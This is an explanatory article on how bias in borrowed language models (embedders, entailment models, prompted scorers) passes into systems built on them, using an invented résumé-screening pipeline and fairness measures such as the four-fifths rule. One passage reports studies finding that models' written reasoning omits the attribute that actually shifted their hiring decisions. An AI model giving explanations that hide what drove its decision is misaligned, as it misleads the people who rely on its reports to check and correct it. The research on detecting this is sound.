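# Bias inherited from off-the-shelf language models by the systems built on them

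## Borrowed models, pipelines and what counts as bias

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to classify, compare or write text. Training one from scratch is expensive, so most organisations that want software to sort résumés, answer customers or check documents build on an existing general-purpose model trained by someone else. The finished system inherits the patterns that model has learned. If the model's output changes because a text contains a woman's name, the system's output may change too, even though the people who built the system did not introduce the difference and perhaps nobody knows about it.

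A *component* is a model used as one part of a larger system. A *pipeline* is a system in which the output of one component becomes the input of another, ending in a decision or a text. *Upstream* refers to the borrowed model before anyone puts it to use, and *downstream* to the system or task it goes into. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) also count safety filters, stored instructions and user preferences as components, and point out that what counts as a single component depends on the observer. A content-moderation service looks like a whole application to an outside auditor, a single part to the developer who calls it, and a series of parts to its provider.

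### Pretrained models and their uses

Pretraining teaches a model to predict hidden words in a text, or the next word. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its *weights*) to make the correct word more probable. Because the text already contains the correct word, nobody has to label anything, and the model can train on far more text than people could annotate. One expensive training run then produces a general representation of language that others can adapt to many tasks.

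Language models learn social associations as well as facts about language. *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models* (K, Gangan and colleagues, 2022) surveys the early evidence. Word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, placed "nurse", "receptionist" and "homemaker" near women and "doctor", "philosopher" and "computer programmer" near men. The prediction task does not separate stereotypes from facts about language, because both make the missing word easier to guess. Bias can also enter later, according to the survey, through the data used to adapt the model to a task or through the learning that happens during that adaptation. If a system built on a borrowed model is biased, whoever adapted the model may therefore have introduced the bias.

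An owner can use a pretrained model in several ways. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples from the task, such as old résumés and recruiters' decisions on them, and so changes the weights. *Prompting* adds instructions to the text the model reads and leaves the weights unchanged. An owner can also use a model unmodified for one narrow job. An *embedder* turns a text into a list of numbers, so that software can find similar texts by comparing the numbers. Other models serve as filters that discard unsuitable texts, checkers that compare a text with a statement, or judges that grade what another model wrote. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system retrieves documents, often with an embedder, and then a language model answers from them.

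Some borrowing happens while a model is still being built. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) classified dependencies among models and datasets into 13 kinds and traced by hand the ancestry of 15 model families from 2023 to 2025. They recorded 2,778 distinct dependencies, with some ancestors nine steps away from the finished model. Models had written, labelled and filtered training data for other models, and *reward models* had rated answers during training. Hong and colleagues separate static dependencies, where a developer uses the upstream model once, from dynamic ones, where the system calls it each time it runs. If a filter used once biased the training data, replacing the filter later won't remove that bias. With a dynamic dependency, the upstream model can change after it has passed a bias test.

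### An invented hiring pipeline

Suppose a firm hiring payroll administrators receives 1,000 applications, 500 from men and 500 from women. It buys access to three models from three suppliers and connects them.

First, the embedder turns the job advertisement and every résumé into lists of numbers. The software then keeps the 400 résumés whose numbers are closest to the advertisement's.

An *entailment model*, or *NLI model* (for natural language inference), then checks each of the 400 résumés against the job's requirements. It classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. If a résumé says "ran payroll for forty staff, 2019 to 2024" and the requirement is "the candidate has at least three years of payroll experience", the model should classify the résumé as implying the requirement. The software keeps only the 200 résumés that the model classifies as implying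 every requirement.

Last, a prompted language model reads each of the 200, gives a score from 0 to 10 and writes a short paragraph explaining the score. The 85 people who score 7 or more get an interview.

The firm has not trained any models. It only wrote the advertisement, the list of requirements and the prompt, and set the two cut-offs. Between application and invitation, the pipeline produces a list of retrieved résumés, entailment verdicts and written reasons, all of which a person could read. Each of these is an *intermediate step*.

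| Component | How it could pass a bias on | Why the firm may not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedder | A women's college or an unusual turn of phrase moves a résumé slightly farther from the advertisement | The supplier does not disclose the training text, and nobody reads the 600 résumés that drop out |
| Entailment model | The same experience counts as proof under one name and as "left open" under another | The supplier tested the model alone, on short benchmark sentences and never on résumés |
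| Language model | Scores shift by a few tenths of a point with the candidate's gender | The cut-off at 7 hides the shift except near the line, and the written reasons may leave gender out |

Disclosure is poor and has recently become worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly scoring of large AI developers, reports an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, with training data among the most opaque subjects. The two editions used different indicators and covered different companies, so the low score is more certain than the size of the drop. Hong and colleagues found dependencies of unknown origin in 14 of their 15 model families, and proportionally more of them where the developer keeps the weights private. Only four of the 15 ancestries included a documented model that assists another at run time or screens its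 output, and these arrangements are the most similar to the hiring pipeline.

Asking the immediate supplier does not solve this. The developers of OLMo 3, which they call fully open, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the licence. Hong and colleagues nevertheless found training prompts several steps upstream that Llama 3.1 had rewritten. A developer who wanted to keep out a particular model's bias would face the same difficulty with less information, since a licence is at least identified by name.

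Testing tends to cover individual components rather than the whole system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a finding by Rismani and colleagues that over 57% of the measures in use for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that look at how the parts of an AI system fit together. About two-thirds of the 58 propose a method instead of applying an existing one, and roughly seven concern hiring. One reason for the focus on components, according to Neumann and Singh, is that each party can usually inspect only the part it manages. So when a downstream system discriminates, it is often unclear whether the upstream model, a later modification or misuse is to blame (*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, 2025).

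The cut-off hides bias in a more mechanical way. Suppose the language model scores women 0.3 points lower than men with the same résumé. A woman who would have scored 8.5 gets 8.2 and is still interviewed, but one who would have scored 7.2 gets 6.9 and is not. The shift lowers every woman's score but changes the outcome only for those who would otherwise have scored just above the cut-off, so a firm that keeps the decisions and discards the scores has little data left for detecting it.

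### Bias as a shift and bias as unfairness

"Bias" can mean unfairness, or it can describe any systematic change in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute in the input. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the descriptive sense. Whether such a change is unfair depends on the task. In one of the paper's experiments, QwQ-32B screened résumés and accepted candidates 4 percentage points more often when the résumé showed stronger Spanish. This may be good judgment for a post that serves Spanish-speaking customers, but it looks arbitrary for a night-shift data clerk. In what follows, "bias" has the descriptive sense.

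The standard way to find such a shift is the *paired test*, which compares the results for two inputs that differ in a single attribute, such as the same résumé under the names "Neil" and "Neila". Because everything else stays fixed, a difference that recurs over many pairs suggests that the attribute is the cause.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran tests of this kind on seven models from 2025, using 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description. Every model showed at least one shift that its written reasoning mostly did not cite as a reason (an *unverbalized bias*). The shifts ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. All the reported shifts on gender favoured women, and all those on race favoured Black candidates. A tester who looked only for harm to those groups would have found none and might have declared the models free of bias.

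A second distinction concerns the place of measurement. *Intrinsic bias* is bias in a model on its own, apart from any application, and *extrinsic bias* is bias in the results of a task or decision. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, measure both. For the intrinsic side they put questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" to a model with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They rescale the two probabilities to add up to one and take the distance between them:

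gap = |p(stereotyped answer) − p(other answer)|

If a model gave "women" a score of 0.7 and "men" a score of 0.3, the gap would be 0.4. This intrinsic measure is taken before the model is used for a task such as assessing loan applications. The extrinsic measure compares how models classify women and men in credit, employment and income datasets.

*Bias transfer* is the carrying over of intrinsic bias into a task. How much of it occurs is disputed, and part of the confusion comes from inconsistent vocabulary. K and colleagues classify bias by its origin, calling it intrinsic when it arises in pretraining and extrinsic when it arises in modelling the task. They would therefore call a skew in hiring decisions intrinsic if it goes back to pretraining, while Arzaghi and colleagues would call the same skew extrinsic because it shows in decisions. The second usage suits auditors better, since they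 always know where a bias was measured but often cannot know where it began.

### Measuring a gap between groups

Three measures are common in audits, and the hiring pipeline can illustrate each. Suppose 50 of its 85 interviews go to men and 35 to women.

The *selection-rate ratio* divides the lower of two groups' selection rates by the higher. The rate is 50 in 500, or 10%, for men and 35 in 500, or 7%, for women, so the ratio is 7/10, or 0.70. Equal rates, which researchers call *demographic parity*, would give a ratio of 1.

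A ratio below 0.80 fails the *four-fifths rule*, which comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in the regulations of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

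Whether a given shift fails the rule depends heavily on how selective the process is. The 3-point difference above fails because the rates are low. If the firm had interviewed 50% of the men and 47% of the women, the difference would still be 3 points, but the ratio would be 0.94, which passes easily. Shifts of the size that Arcuschin and colleagues measured can therefore pass the rule when a system accepts about half of applicants.

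Under the guidelines, the agencies also do not usually expect an employer to examine the individual components of a selection process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. An embedder that drops qualified women and a language model that overrates the women who remain could make errors that cancel out in the overall result, and neither would draw attention.

On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines embody an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on discrimination in employment. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The plan would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. The ratio can still be used as a calculation whatever happens to the rule.

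The remaining measures compare how the system treats people who deserve the same result, so they also require knowing who could do the job. Suppose careful reviewers find that 100 of the men and 100 of the women are qualified, and the system selects 40 of those men and 30 of those women for interviews. The *true positive rate*, the share of qualified people whom the system selects, is 40% for men and 30% for women. The women's rate minus the men's, usually called the *equal opportunity difference*, is −10 percentage points.

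The other interviews went to 10 of the 400 unqualified men and 5 of the 400 unqualified women. These shares, 2.5% and 1.25%, are the *false positive rates*, and the gap between them is 1.25 percentage points. A false positive in hiring helps the candidate, but in a system that flags benefit claims for fraud it is a false accusation, so the group with the higher rate is harmed more. A system meets *equalized odds*, one of the criteria that Arzaghi and colleagues apply, when both the true positive and the false positive rates are equal across groups.

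The measures can give conflicting results for the same system. Suppose that 100 of the men but only 60 of the women were qualified, and that the pipeline interviewed exactly half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. Both error-rate gaps would be zero. But the selection rates would be 10% and 6%, a ratio of 0.6, so the pipeline would fail the four-fifths rule. Which result should take priority depends on why fewer of the women were qualified, and the pipeline's output can't show that.

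In practice, firms often choose a bias measure based on the data they have. They can calculate selection rates from a list of applicants and a list of invitations. For true and false positive rates, they also need to know how rejected applicants would have performed, which employers seldom learn, so they usually rely on recruiters' opinions instead. If the recruiters undervalue the same women's résumés as the model does, those women are not counted as qualified, and the measured gap in true positive rates is smaller than the real one.

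## Biases of entailment models and the systems that use them

The entailment model in the hiring pipeline compares a *premise* (the résumé) with a *hypothesis* (the requirement). If the premise is "Dana ran payroll for forty staff from 2019 to 2024", the hypothesis "Dana has worked in payroll" follows from it, so the correct label is *entailment*. "Dana has never handled payroll" conflicts with the premise (*contradiction*), and "Dana has a degree in accounting" may be true or false (*neutral*). A trained model assigns each label a probability, and the three add up to one.

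The usual definition of entailment, which Luo and Glass (2023) use in *Logic Against Bias*, is looser than the one in logic. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is likely to be true when the premise is. This definition can let stereotypes count as entailment. Most nurses are women, so if a premise mentions a nurse, "the nurse is a woman" is likely to be true of a random nurse. Bias tests nevertheless accept only "neutral" for such a pair, because the text does not give the nurse's gender and a system that acts on the guess will be wrong about male nurses.

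### How one model does several jobs

Developers usually make an entailment model by fine-tuning a pretrained model on labelled sentence pairs. The best-known collections of pairs are SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus) and MNLI (a multi-genre collection of about 400,000 pairs). Published models are often named after the pretrained model and the collection used to fine-tune it. For example, "roberta-large-mnli" is the large version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI, and "bart-large-mnli" is the equivalent for BART.

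A *zero-shot classifier* sorts texts into categories without training examples for those categories. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, explain how an entailment model can serve as one. The software takes the text as the premise, turns each candidate label into a hypothesis with a template, and compares the resulting entailment probabilities. Bahjat (2025), in *Automated document processing system for government agencies using DBNET++ and BART models*, uses bart-large-mnli this way with no further training. The system inserts the labels "Invoice", "Report", "Letter" and "Form" into the template "This text is about [label]" and picks the label with the highest entailment probability. The paper's accuracy of 92.88% is for finding text in images. Bahjat shows examples of the sorting but gives no error rate for it.

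For fact checking, the software splits an answer into single claims and uses each claim as a hypothesis, with passages from a trusted document as premises. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this with an entailment version of DeBERTa-v3-large, another pretrained model. For a claim c and passages k, its score is the best support minus the worst conflict:

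score(c) = max P(entailment | k, c) − max P(contradiction | k, c)

The two maxima may come from different passages.

A hallucination detector looks for statements that a language model has made up. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) needs no trusted document. It samples several more answers to the same question and uses the entailment model to check whether they contradict the original, on the reasoning that invented details vary from one answer to the next. For sentence rᵢ of the original answer and the nth sampled answer Sⁿ:

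P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

S_NLI(i) = (1/N) Σₙ P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ)

Here z_e and z_c are the model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction, and N is the number of sampled answers. A result near 1 suggests the sentence is invented.

Because the formula leaves out the neutral class, it can turn a very small bias in the model's probabilities into a large one in the score. Suppose a model gives a pair of sentences probabilities of 0.01 for entailment, 0.96 for neutral and 0.03 for contradiction. The pair is plainly neutral, but the formula returns 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. If changing a name swapped the two small probabilities, the formula would return 0.25.

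Researchers still use these models and methods. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes SelfCheckGPT among the 16 hallucination detectors it compares. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies bart-large-mnli to financial language. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) uses the same model to check generated answers against retrieved documents. The model gives a contradiction probability of about 0.99 both to contradictions and to unrelated text, so the checker relies on entailment alone and returns an inconclusive 0.5 when no document gives a meaningful entailment signal.

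In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared BART-MNLI with Llama, Claude and Gemini models on 900 Reddit comments about false claims, and they still call BART-MNLI a strong, cheap baseline where no labelled data exist. Its performance varies widely between datasets, though. In *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot classification, bart-large-mnli averages 0.53 over 22 datasets, with scores from 0.08 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A newer entailment model, modernbert-large-nli, averages 0.59. These papers show that researchers still use the older models, but not how many commercial systems contain one.

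### How the training data create biases

Much of the text in SNLI and MNLI comes from crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks. In the procedure that Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021) describe in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, a worker receives a premise from an existing text and writes one sentence that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that is neutral. If the premise mentions only "a person at a desk", a worker who wants to add a gender or a job has to invent it, and people tend to choose what they expect.

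*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) looks for such expectations with pointwise mutual information, a measure that Rudinger and colleagues had applied to these data in 2017:

PMI(w₁, w₂) = log [p(w₁, w₂) / (p(w₁) p(w₂))]

In SNLI's hypotheses, which crowd workers wrote, words for men occur with words about violence, work and physical activity more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Examples include "wrestling", "suits", "poker" and "chess". The same analysis shows the same themes for men in versions of SNLI with hypotheses written by language models. A developer who replaces crowd workers with a language model therefore can't assume that doing so removes the stereotypes.

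Crowd workers also leave clues to the label itself. A quick way to contradict "A man is cooking" is to write "Nobody is cooking". If enough workers do this, the word "nobody" becomes a sign of contradiction, and a model can guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Researchers call such clues *annotation artifacts*. In the hiring pipeline, they would make the verdict depend partly on how the firm phrased a requirement, regardless of the résumé. That would affect men and women equally, but it could move everybody's scores closer to a cut-off, where a small difference between groups has more effect. The wording of a hypothesis can matter a great deal. In one case, Lee and colleagues raised a classifier's score from 0.31 to 0.54 by replacing general labels with labels specific to the topic.

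Another shortcut is word overlap. "The manager trained the clerk" and "The clerk trained the manager" contain the same words, and a model that has learned to associate shared words with entailment will tend to label the pair as entailment. Ma and colleagues tested BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that targets this shortcut. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the model scored 53.0%, where guessing gives about 50%. Three correction methods raised the score to between 64.5% and 67.3% but did not really improve zero-shot classification.

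Ma and colleagues also randomly shuffled the words of their test inputs. On news topics, 85% of the MNLI model's predictions stayed the same and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. On film reviews, 84% stayed the same. The model depends heavily on which words appear and little on their order, so it will probably also use the fact that some job titles appear more often with "he" than with "she", although the shuffling experiment did not involve gender.

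Fine-tuning data does not account for all of the bias in entailment models. BERT without any entailment training did as well as the entailment models on several of Ma and colleagues' classification tasks, so much of the relevant association was present before fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues point out that once a pretrained model has been fine-tuned, its predictions no longer show whether a bias came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

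Separate training runs can also produce different models. Ma and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI five times with varied settings and random starting points. The five models scored between 90.0% and 90.8% on MNLI's development set, but their accuracy at classifying a set of Yahoo questions by topic ranged from 26.9% to 50.2%. If accuracy can differ this much between models that score almost the same on the benchmark, bias may differ too, and an audit of one version of a model is weak evidence about another version from the same recipe.

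### Tests with occupations and gender

Dev, Li and colleagues (2020), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, devised the test that most later work builds on. They filled the template "The [subject] [verb] a/an [object]" with 164 occupations, 27 verbs and 184 objects. The premise names an occupation, as in "The accountant ate a bagel", and the hypothesis replaces it with a gendered word, as in "The man ate a bagel". This gave over two million pairs, all of which should be labelled neutral.

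The models came nowhere near that. The average probability of "neutral" was 0.39 with GloVe word embeddings, 0.42 with ELMo and 0.42 with BERT, against an ideal of 1. Neutral was the most probable label for only about 40% of pairs. With the GloVe model, the premise "The driver owns a cabinet" gave the following results:

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man owns a cabinet | 0.497 | 0.238 | 0.264 |
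| The woman owns a cabinet | 0.040 | 0.306 | 0.654 |

SelfCheckGPT's formula converts these numbers to contradiction scores of 0.35 for the man and 0.94 for the woman. A detector with this component would flag a sentence about a female driver as probably invented, but not the same sentence about a male driver.

Gender bias is not the only cause of a low neutral score, however. The two sentences in each pair share every word but one, so the overlap shortcut alone would push the model towards entailment. An experiment by Dev and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They removed the direction that distinguishes "he" from "she" from the GloVe embeddings, and the average neutral probability rose from 0.387 to 0.480. Removing random directions instead lowered it slightly. Gender information therefore caused part of the error, but more than half of the probability still went to wrong labels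 after the correction. The remaining error could be ordinary error or come from gender information that the correction missed. Accuracy on SNLI rose slightly, from 86.98% to 87.20%.

The same paper compares adjectives with nationalities and religions, as in "The evil person crashed a car" and "The French person crashed a car". The GloVe model's most probable label was something other than "neutral" for about a quarter of these pairs. In one example, it predicted with probability 0.842 that a rude person visiting the bishop entails an Uzbekistani person visiting the bishop.

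Sharma and colleagues used a test closer to the way zero-shot classifiers work. They took short premises from existing datasets, with 38 occupations equally represented, and paired each premise with hypotheses such as "This text talks about a female occupation" and its male counterpart. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and BART, each fine-tuned on SNLI or MNLI. The entailment probabilities of the two hypotheses differed by 16 to 43 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the data. BART fine-tuned on MNLI had the smallest gap and gave both hypotheses the same label for 86% of premises from MNLI.

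Like SelfCheckGPT, Sharma and colleagues discard the neutral class before calculating probabilities. The gaps they report therefore apply to systems that do the same, and probably overstate the difference in systems that keep all three labels. For occupations that men dominate, BART with MNLI gave the male hypothesis the higher entailment probability in 90% of cases. For occupations that women dominate, it gave the female hypothesis the higher probability in only 39%. The model thus leaned towards "male" in both groups, though more strongly in the first, which suggests something other than simple stereotyping. Sharma and colleagues removed premises containing personal names because the models' sensitivity to names added to the bias. This makes their comparison cleaner, but it leaves out the effect of names, which matters for systems that read résumés.

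### BBNLI and the difference between bias and brittleness

The word embeddings that Dev and colleagues tested are now mostly of historical interest. But a published entailment model's weights do not change, so anyone who downloads bart-large-mnli today gets the same model that earlier users did, and a fair test of it remains valid. The benchmark can still become outdated if models answer its particular sentences correctly but get others wrong.

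BBNLI is a set of about 2,300 premise-hypothesis pairs on gender, race and religion. The premises come from real texts, and the hypotheses are generalisations that either express a stereotype or reverse it, so the correct answer is always "neutral". *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (Baldini, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) found that four public entailment models, based on ALBERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and BART, averaged 95.3% on BBNLI. An auditor could easily have concluded from these scores that the models had little bias.

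Baldini and colleagues then made a harder version, BBNLI-next. They masked words in the hypotheses and had a BERT model propose 20 replacements for each, producing variations such as "It is difficult and rare for women to be the income producer". They kept a hypothesis only if at least one of three entailment models got it wrong, and checked by hand that it still expressed a stereotype or its reverse. Finally, they added a counterpart of each sentence with the groups exchanged. On the resulting 12,860 pairs, the four models averaged 57.5% accuracy. ELECTRA scored 33.8%, and the other three ranged from 60.2% to 68.9%.

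Part of this fall comes from the selection, since the filter removed whatever all three models got right, so the 57.5% does not estimate how often such models fail on ordinary text. But ALBERT, which was not used in the filtering, still scored only 68.9%, so the sentences are not difficult only for the three models used to select them. A high score on BBNLI is therefore very little evidence in an audit, because changing a few words in its hypotheses is enough to expose errors.

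Some of those errors do not depend on the group named in the sentence. Given a premise about the wealth gap between Black and white Americans, a model wrongly labelled both "White people live in clean and stable households" and the same sentence about Black people as contradictions. Baldini and colleagues call this *brittleness*, and count an error as evidence of bias when the answer changes with the group.

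An overall score can hide errors by cancelling them. For ALBERT on BBNLI-next, the score for errors that agree with stereotypes was 15.40 and the score for errors that go against them was 15.68. The usual aggregate subtracts one from the other and comes out close to zero, as it would for a model with no errors. For ELECTRA on race, the two scores were 45.92 and 22.94, so the aggregate shows a clear lean. A tester needs the results for each pair of sentences, because the totals don't show whether the same premise received different answers for different groups.

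A 2025 survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, similarly warns that the results of entailment-based bias tests in general may reflect artifacts of entailment datasets more than social bias.

### Entailment scores and probability scores disagree

Many bias tests compare the probabilities a language model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and to a counterpart about another group, instead of asking for an entailment verdict. If both methods measured the same bias, models that score badly on one should score badly on the other. Felkner, Lim and May (2025) tested this in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, using stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people that community members had reported in a survey.

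They converted an existing probability test into 38,144 sets of three sentences. Each set pairs a hypothesis containing the stereotype with two premises, one mentioning the minority ("James is queer") and one mentioning the majority ("James is heterosexual"). Their main entailment score is the percentage of sets in which the stereotype has a higher entailment probability with the minority premise than with the majority premise. On both tests, 50 is ideal and higher numbers mean more stereotyping. They applied the tests to nine models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, each in its original form and in two *debiased* forms, one trained further on news and the other on Twitter posts from the community.

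The two kinds of score were only weakly related. The highest R² between them was 0.328, so a straight-line fit from one score accounts for at most a third of the variation in the other. Felkner and colleagues also tried eight ways of turning entailment probabilities into a bias score. Only five of the 28 possible pairs of these methods had an R² above 0.5, and in some of those five the two methods have nearly the same definition.

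The disagreement would change an auditor's conclusion about whether debiasing had worked. After training on Twitter posts, the probability score fell in all nine models, but the entailment score rose in three of them:

| Model | Probability score, before → after | Entailment score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base Uncased | 74.49 → 41.05 | 62.53 → 51.43 |
| BERT Large Cased | 70.69 → 56.94 | 63.22 → 70.68 |
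| RoBERTa Base | 69.18 → 54.34 | 73.48 → 77.65 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 55.83 → 38.73 | 59.93 → 72.39 |

Felkner and colleagues found the entailment score sensitive to the wording of particular stereotypes, so it can't be taken as the true score. They recommend using both methods together with tests on the final task. Each model went through entailment fine-tuning only once, and given how much Ma and colleagues' five runs differed, some of the movement in the entailment column may be chance. The correlation with probability scores rests on only six models in three versions each, and the largest model in the study has 1.61 billion parameters, which Felkner and colleagues describe as small by today's standards.

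### Evidence that entailment training reduces stereotyping

Luo and Glass reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the tests above. They compared entailment models with models that measure how similar two sentences are, including embedders trained with SimCSE. They argue that similarity training rewards a model for placing "nurse" near "woman" because the words occur together. Entailment training includes many pairs of similar sentences whose correct label is neutral or contradiction, so a model can't rely on similarity alone to get the answer right.

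In one test, the models had to link 65 professions to masculine or feminine nouns such as "uncle" and "aunt". The fairness score is 100 when a model links professions to each gender equally often, and 0 when it always links them to the same gender. With RoBERTa as the base, SimCSE trained with labelled data scored 42.9 and the entailment model scored 87.5. The entailment models also did better on StereoSet, a general test of stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession.

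The comparison with a plain pretrained model is less clear. BERT without SimCSE or entailment training had a fairness score of 91.3 on professions, above the 68.6 of the BERT entailment model. But plain BERT recognised the gender of words like "aunt" only 64% of the time, compared with 100% for the entailment model, and a model that hardly distinguishes the genders can't favour one consistently.

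These findings are compatible with those of Dev and Sharma. Luo and Glass tested whether entailment models are less stereotyped than similarity models, while the earlier tests measured how far entailment models are from neutral. A model can be less stereotyped than an embedder and still treat men and women differently. For the hiring pipeline, the result suggests that the embedder may deserve at least as much suspicion as the entailment model, although nobody in these studies tested résumés. The models had around 350 million parameters, the tests covered only two genders, and Luo and Glass acknowledge known faults in StereoSet.

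An entailment model's fairness score also depends on whether a system uses its probabilities or only its final labels. The scores above come from comparing entailment probabilities. When Luo and Glass used only the final label, fairness on professions rose from 68.6 to 98.4 for BERT, from 87.5 to 95.8 for RoBERTa and from 80.6 to 97.5 for DeBERTa. Using only the label removes the difference between two sentences that have different entailment probabilities but are both labelled neutral, whereas a system that ranks people by probability keeps that difference.

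### From a small shift to a different decision

Suppose the hiring firm, hoping to let fewer unqualified people through, now requires an entailment probability of at least 0.80 instead of accepting the most probable label. For a résumé that clearly meets the requirement of three years' payroll experience, the model returns 0.83 under the name Daniel and 0.76 when the same résumé carries the name Danielle. Only Daniel goes on to the next stage.

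Both would have passed under the old rule, since 0.76 is far above what either of the other two labels could receive. The model's bias is the same under both rules, but the firm's choice of cut-off determines whether that bias affects this candidate.

The number of people a shift in scores affects depends on how many scores lie near the cutoff. Suppose 200 men and 200 women with equally good résumés need a score of 0.80 to pass, and every woman's score is 0.07 lower than it would be under a man's name. If 110 men pass, 30 of them with scores below 0.87, then only 80 women pass. The selection-rate ratio is 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. If most scores lie close to 0 or 1 and only four of the 110 men score below 0.87, then 106 women pass and the ratio is 0.96. An auditor who knows only the average shift of 0.07 can't tell these situations apart.

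How a system combines the scores of several claims also matters. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, averages the entailment probabilities of all the claims in an answer, so a shift of 0.07 in one claim out of ten moves the answer's score by 0.007. If a system instead scored an answer by its worst-supported claim, the same shift in that claim would move the score by the full 0.07.

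A cut-off also assumes that higher scores mean better evidence, which does not always hold. Cherif measured how often an entailment-based detector scores an invented answer above a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Depending on the subject and on the model that wrote the answers, the results ranged from 0.773 down to 0.333, which is worse than guessing. The test used only 50 questions per subject and small language models. Still, when a component's ordinary errors are this large, the difference between 0.83 and 0.76 is a poor reason to treat two people differently, even before considering bias.

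### Missing evidence from complete systems and dialects

No published study seems to have measured a difference between groups in a complete system's decisions and traced it to the entailment component. The tests above examine the component alone, mostly on sentences written for them. The papers from 2025 and 2026 that use such components in larger systems mainly report accuracy, cost or error detection. The example of Daniel and Danielle therefore describes something that could happen, but how often it does in real systems is unknown.

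Dialect is a likely source of bias because it can change the whole premise, not just one word. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) rewrote standard language tests, including MNLI, using 11 features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). "She studies linguistics" becomes "She study linguistics", and "He doesn't have a camera" becomes "He don't have no camera". Three AAVE speakers judged each of 2,556 sample sentences covering ten of the features, and a majority accepted 91% to 98% of the sentences for each feature. They found that these features can lower a model's performance even though the meaning is unchanged. The rewritten sentences contain far more dialect features than most real writing does, so the effect on ordinary text may be smaller.

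The second example could cause particular trouble for an entailment model because it adds a negative word without adding a negation. If a model has learned from crowd workers' habits to associate negative words with contradiction, it may score the AAVE sentence differently just because of the extra word. Ziems and colleagues' method of changing one feature at a time could be used to test current models for this.

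The nearest recent evidence concerns general language models. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) tested Mistral, Llama, Falcon, Flan and GPT models on deciding whether a text supports or opposes something. The average gap in equal opportunity ranged from 0.04 for GPT to 0.09 for Mistral between African American and standard English, and from 0.07 to 0.20 between simple and complex writing. Dialect can therefore shift the output of a zero-shot classifier, but we can't use these figures to estimate the effect in bart-large-mnli or roberta-large-mnli, which work differently and were trained on different data.

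## Whether a model's bias survives fine-tuning and prompting

Auditors often have only a published bias score for a general-purpose model that a developer has since fine-tuned or given a prompt. Whether that score still describes the model depends on how the fine-tuning or prompt changed its bias.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name *bias transfer hypothesis* to the idea that a pretrained model's bias carries over after fine-tuning. In its strong form, the stereotypes in a pretrained model transfer to the tasks people fine-tune it for and do harm there. In its weaker form, other causes may contribute, but the pretrained model determines at least most of the harm. Even the weaker form claims a lot, because a pretrained model could pass on enough bias to matter to an applicant near a cut-off while most of the gap between groups came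 from somewhere else.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, a *masked* language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. They fine-tuned it for two classification tasks.

In one task, the model predicts a person's occupation from an online biography. The data contain over 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations. The pronouns are missing from the text, so the model can pick up gender only from other words, such as "mother". The downstream bias for an occupation y is a ratio of true positive rates:

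bias(y) = TPR(y, she/her) / TPR(y, he/him)

A ratio below 1 for surgeons means that the classifier recognises surgeons less often when their biographies originally used "she" than when they used "he". To measure the upstream bias, the researchers compared the probabilities RoBERTa gives to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon", after correcting for how probable each pronoun is when the occupation is hidden.

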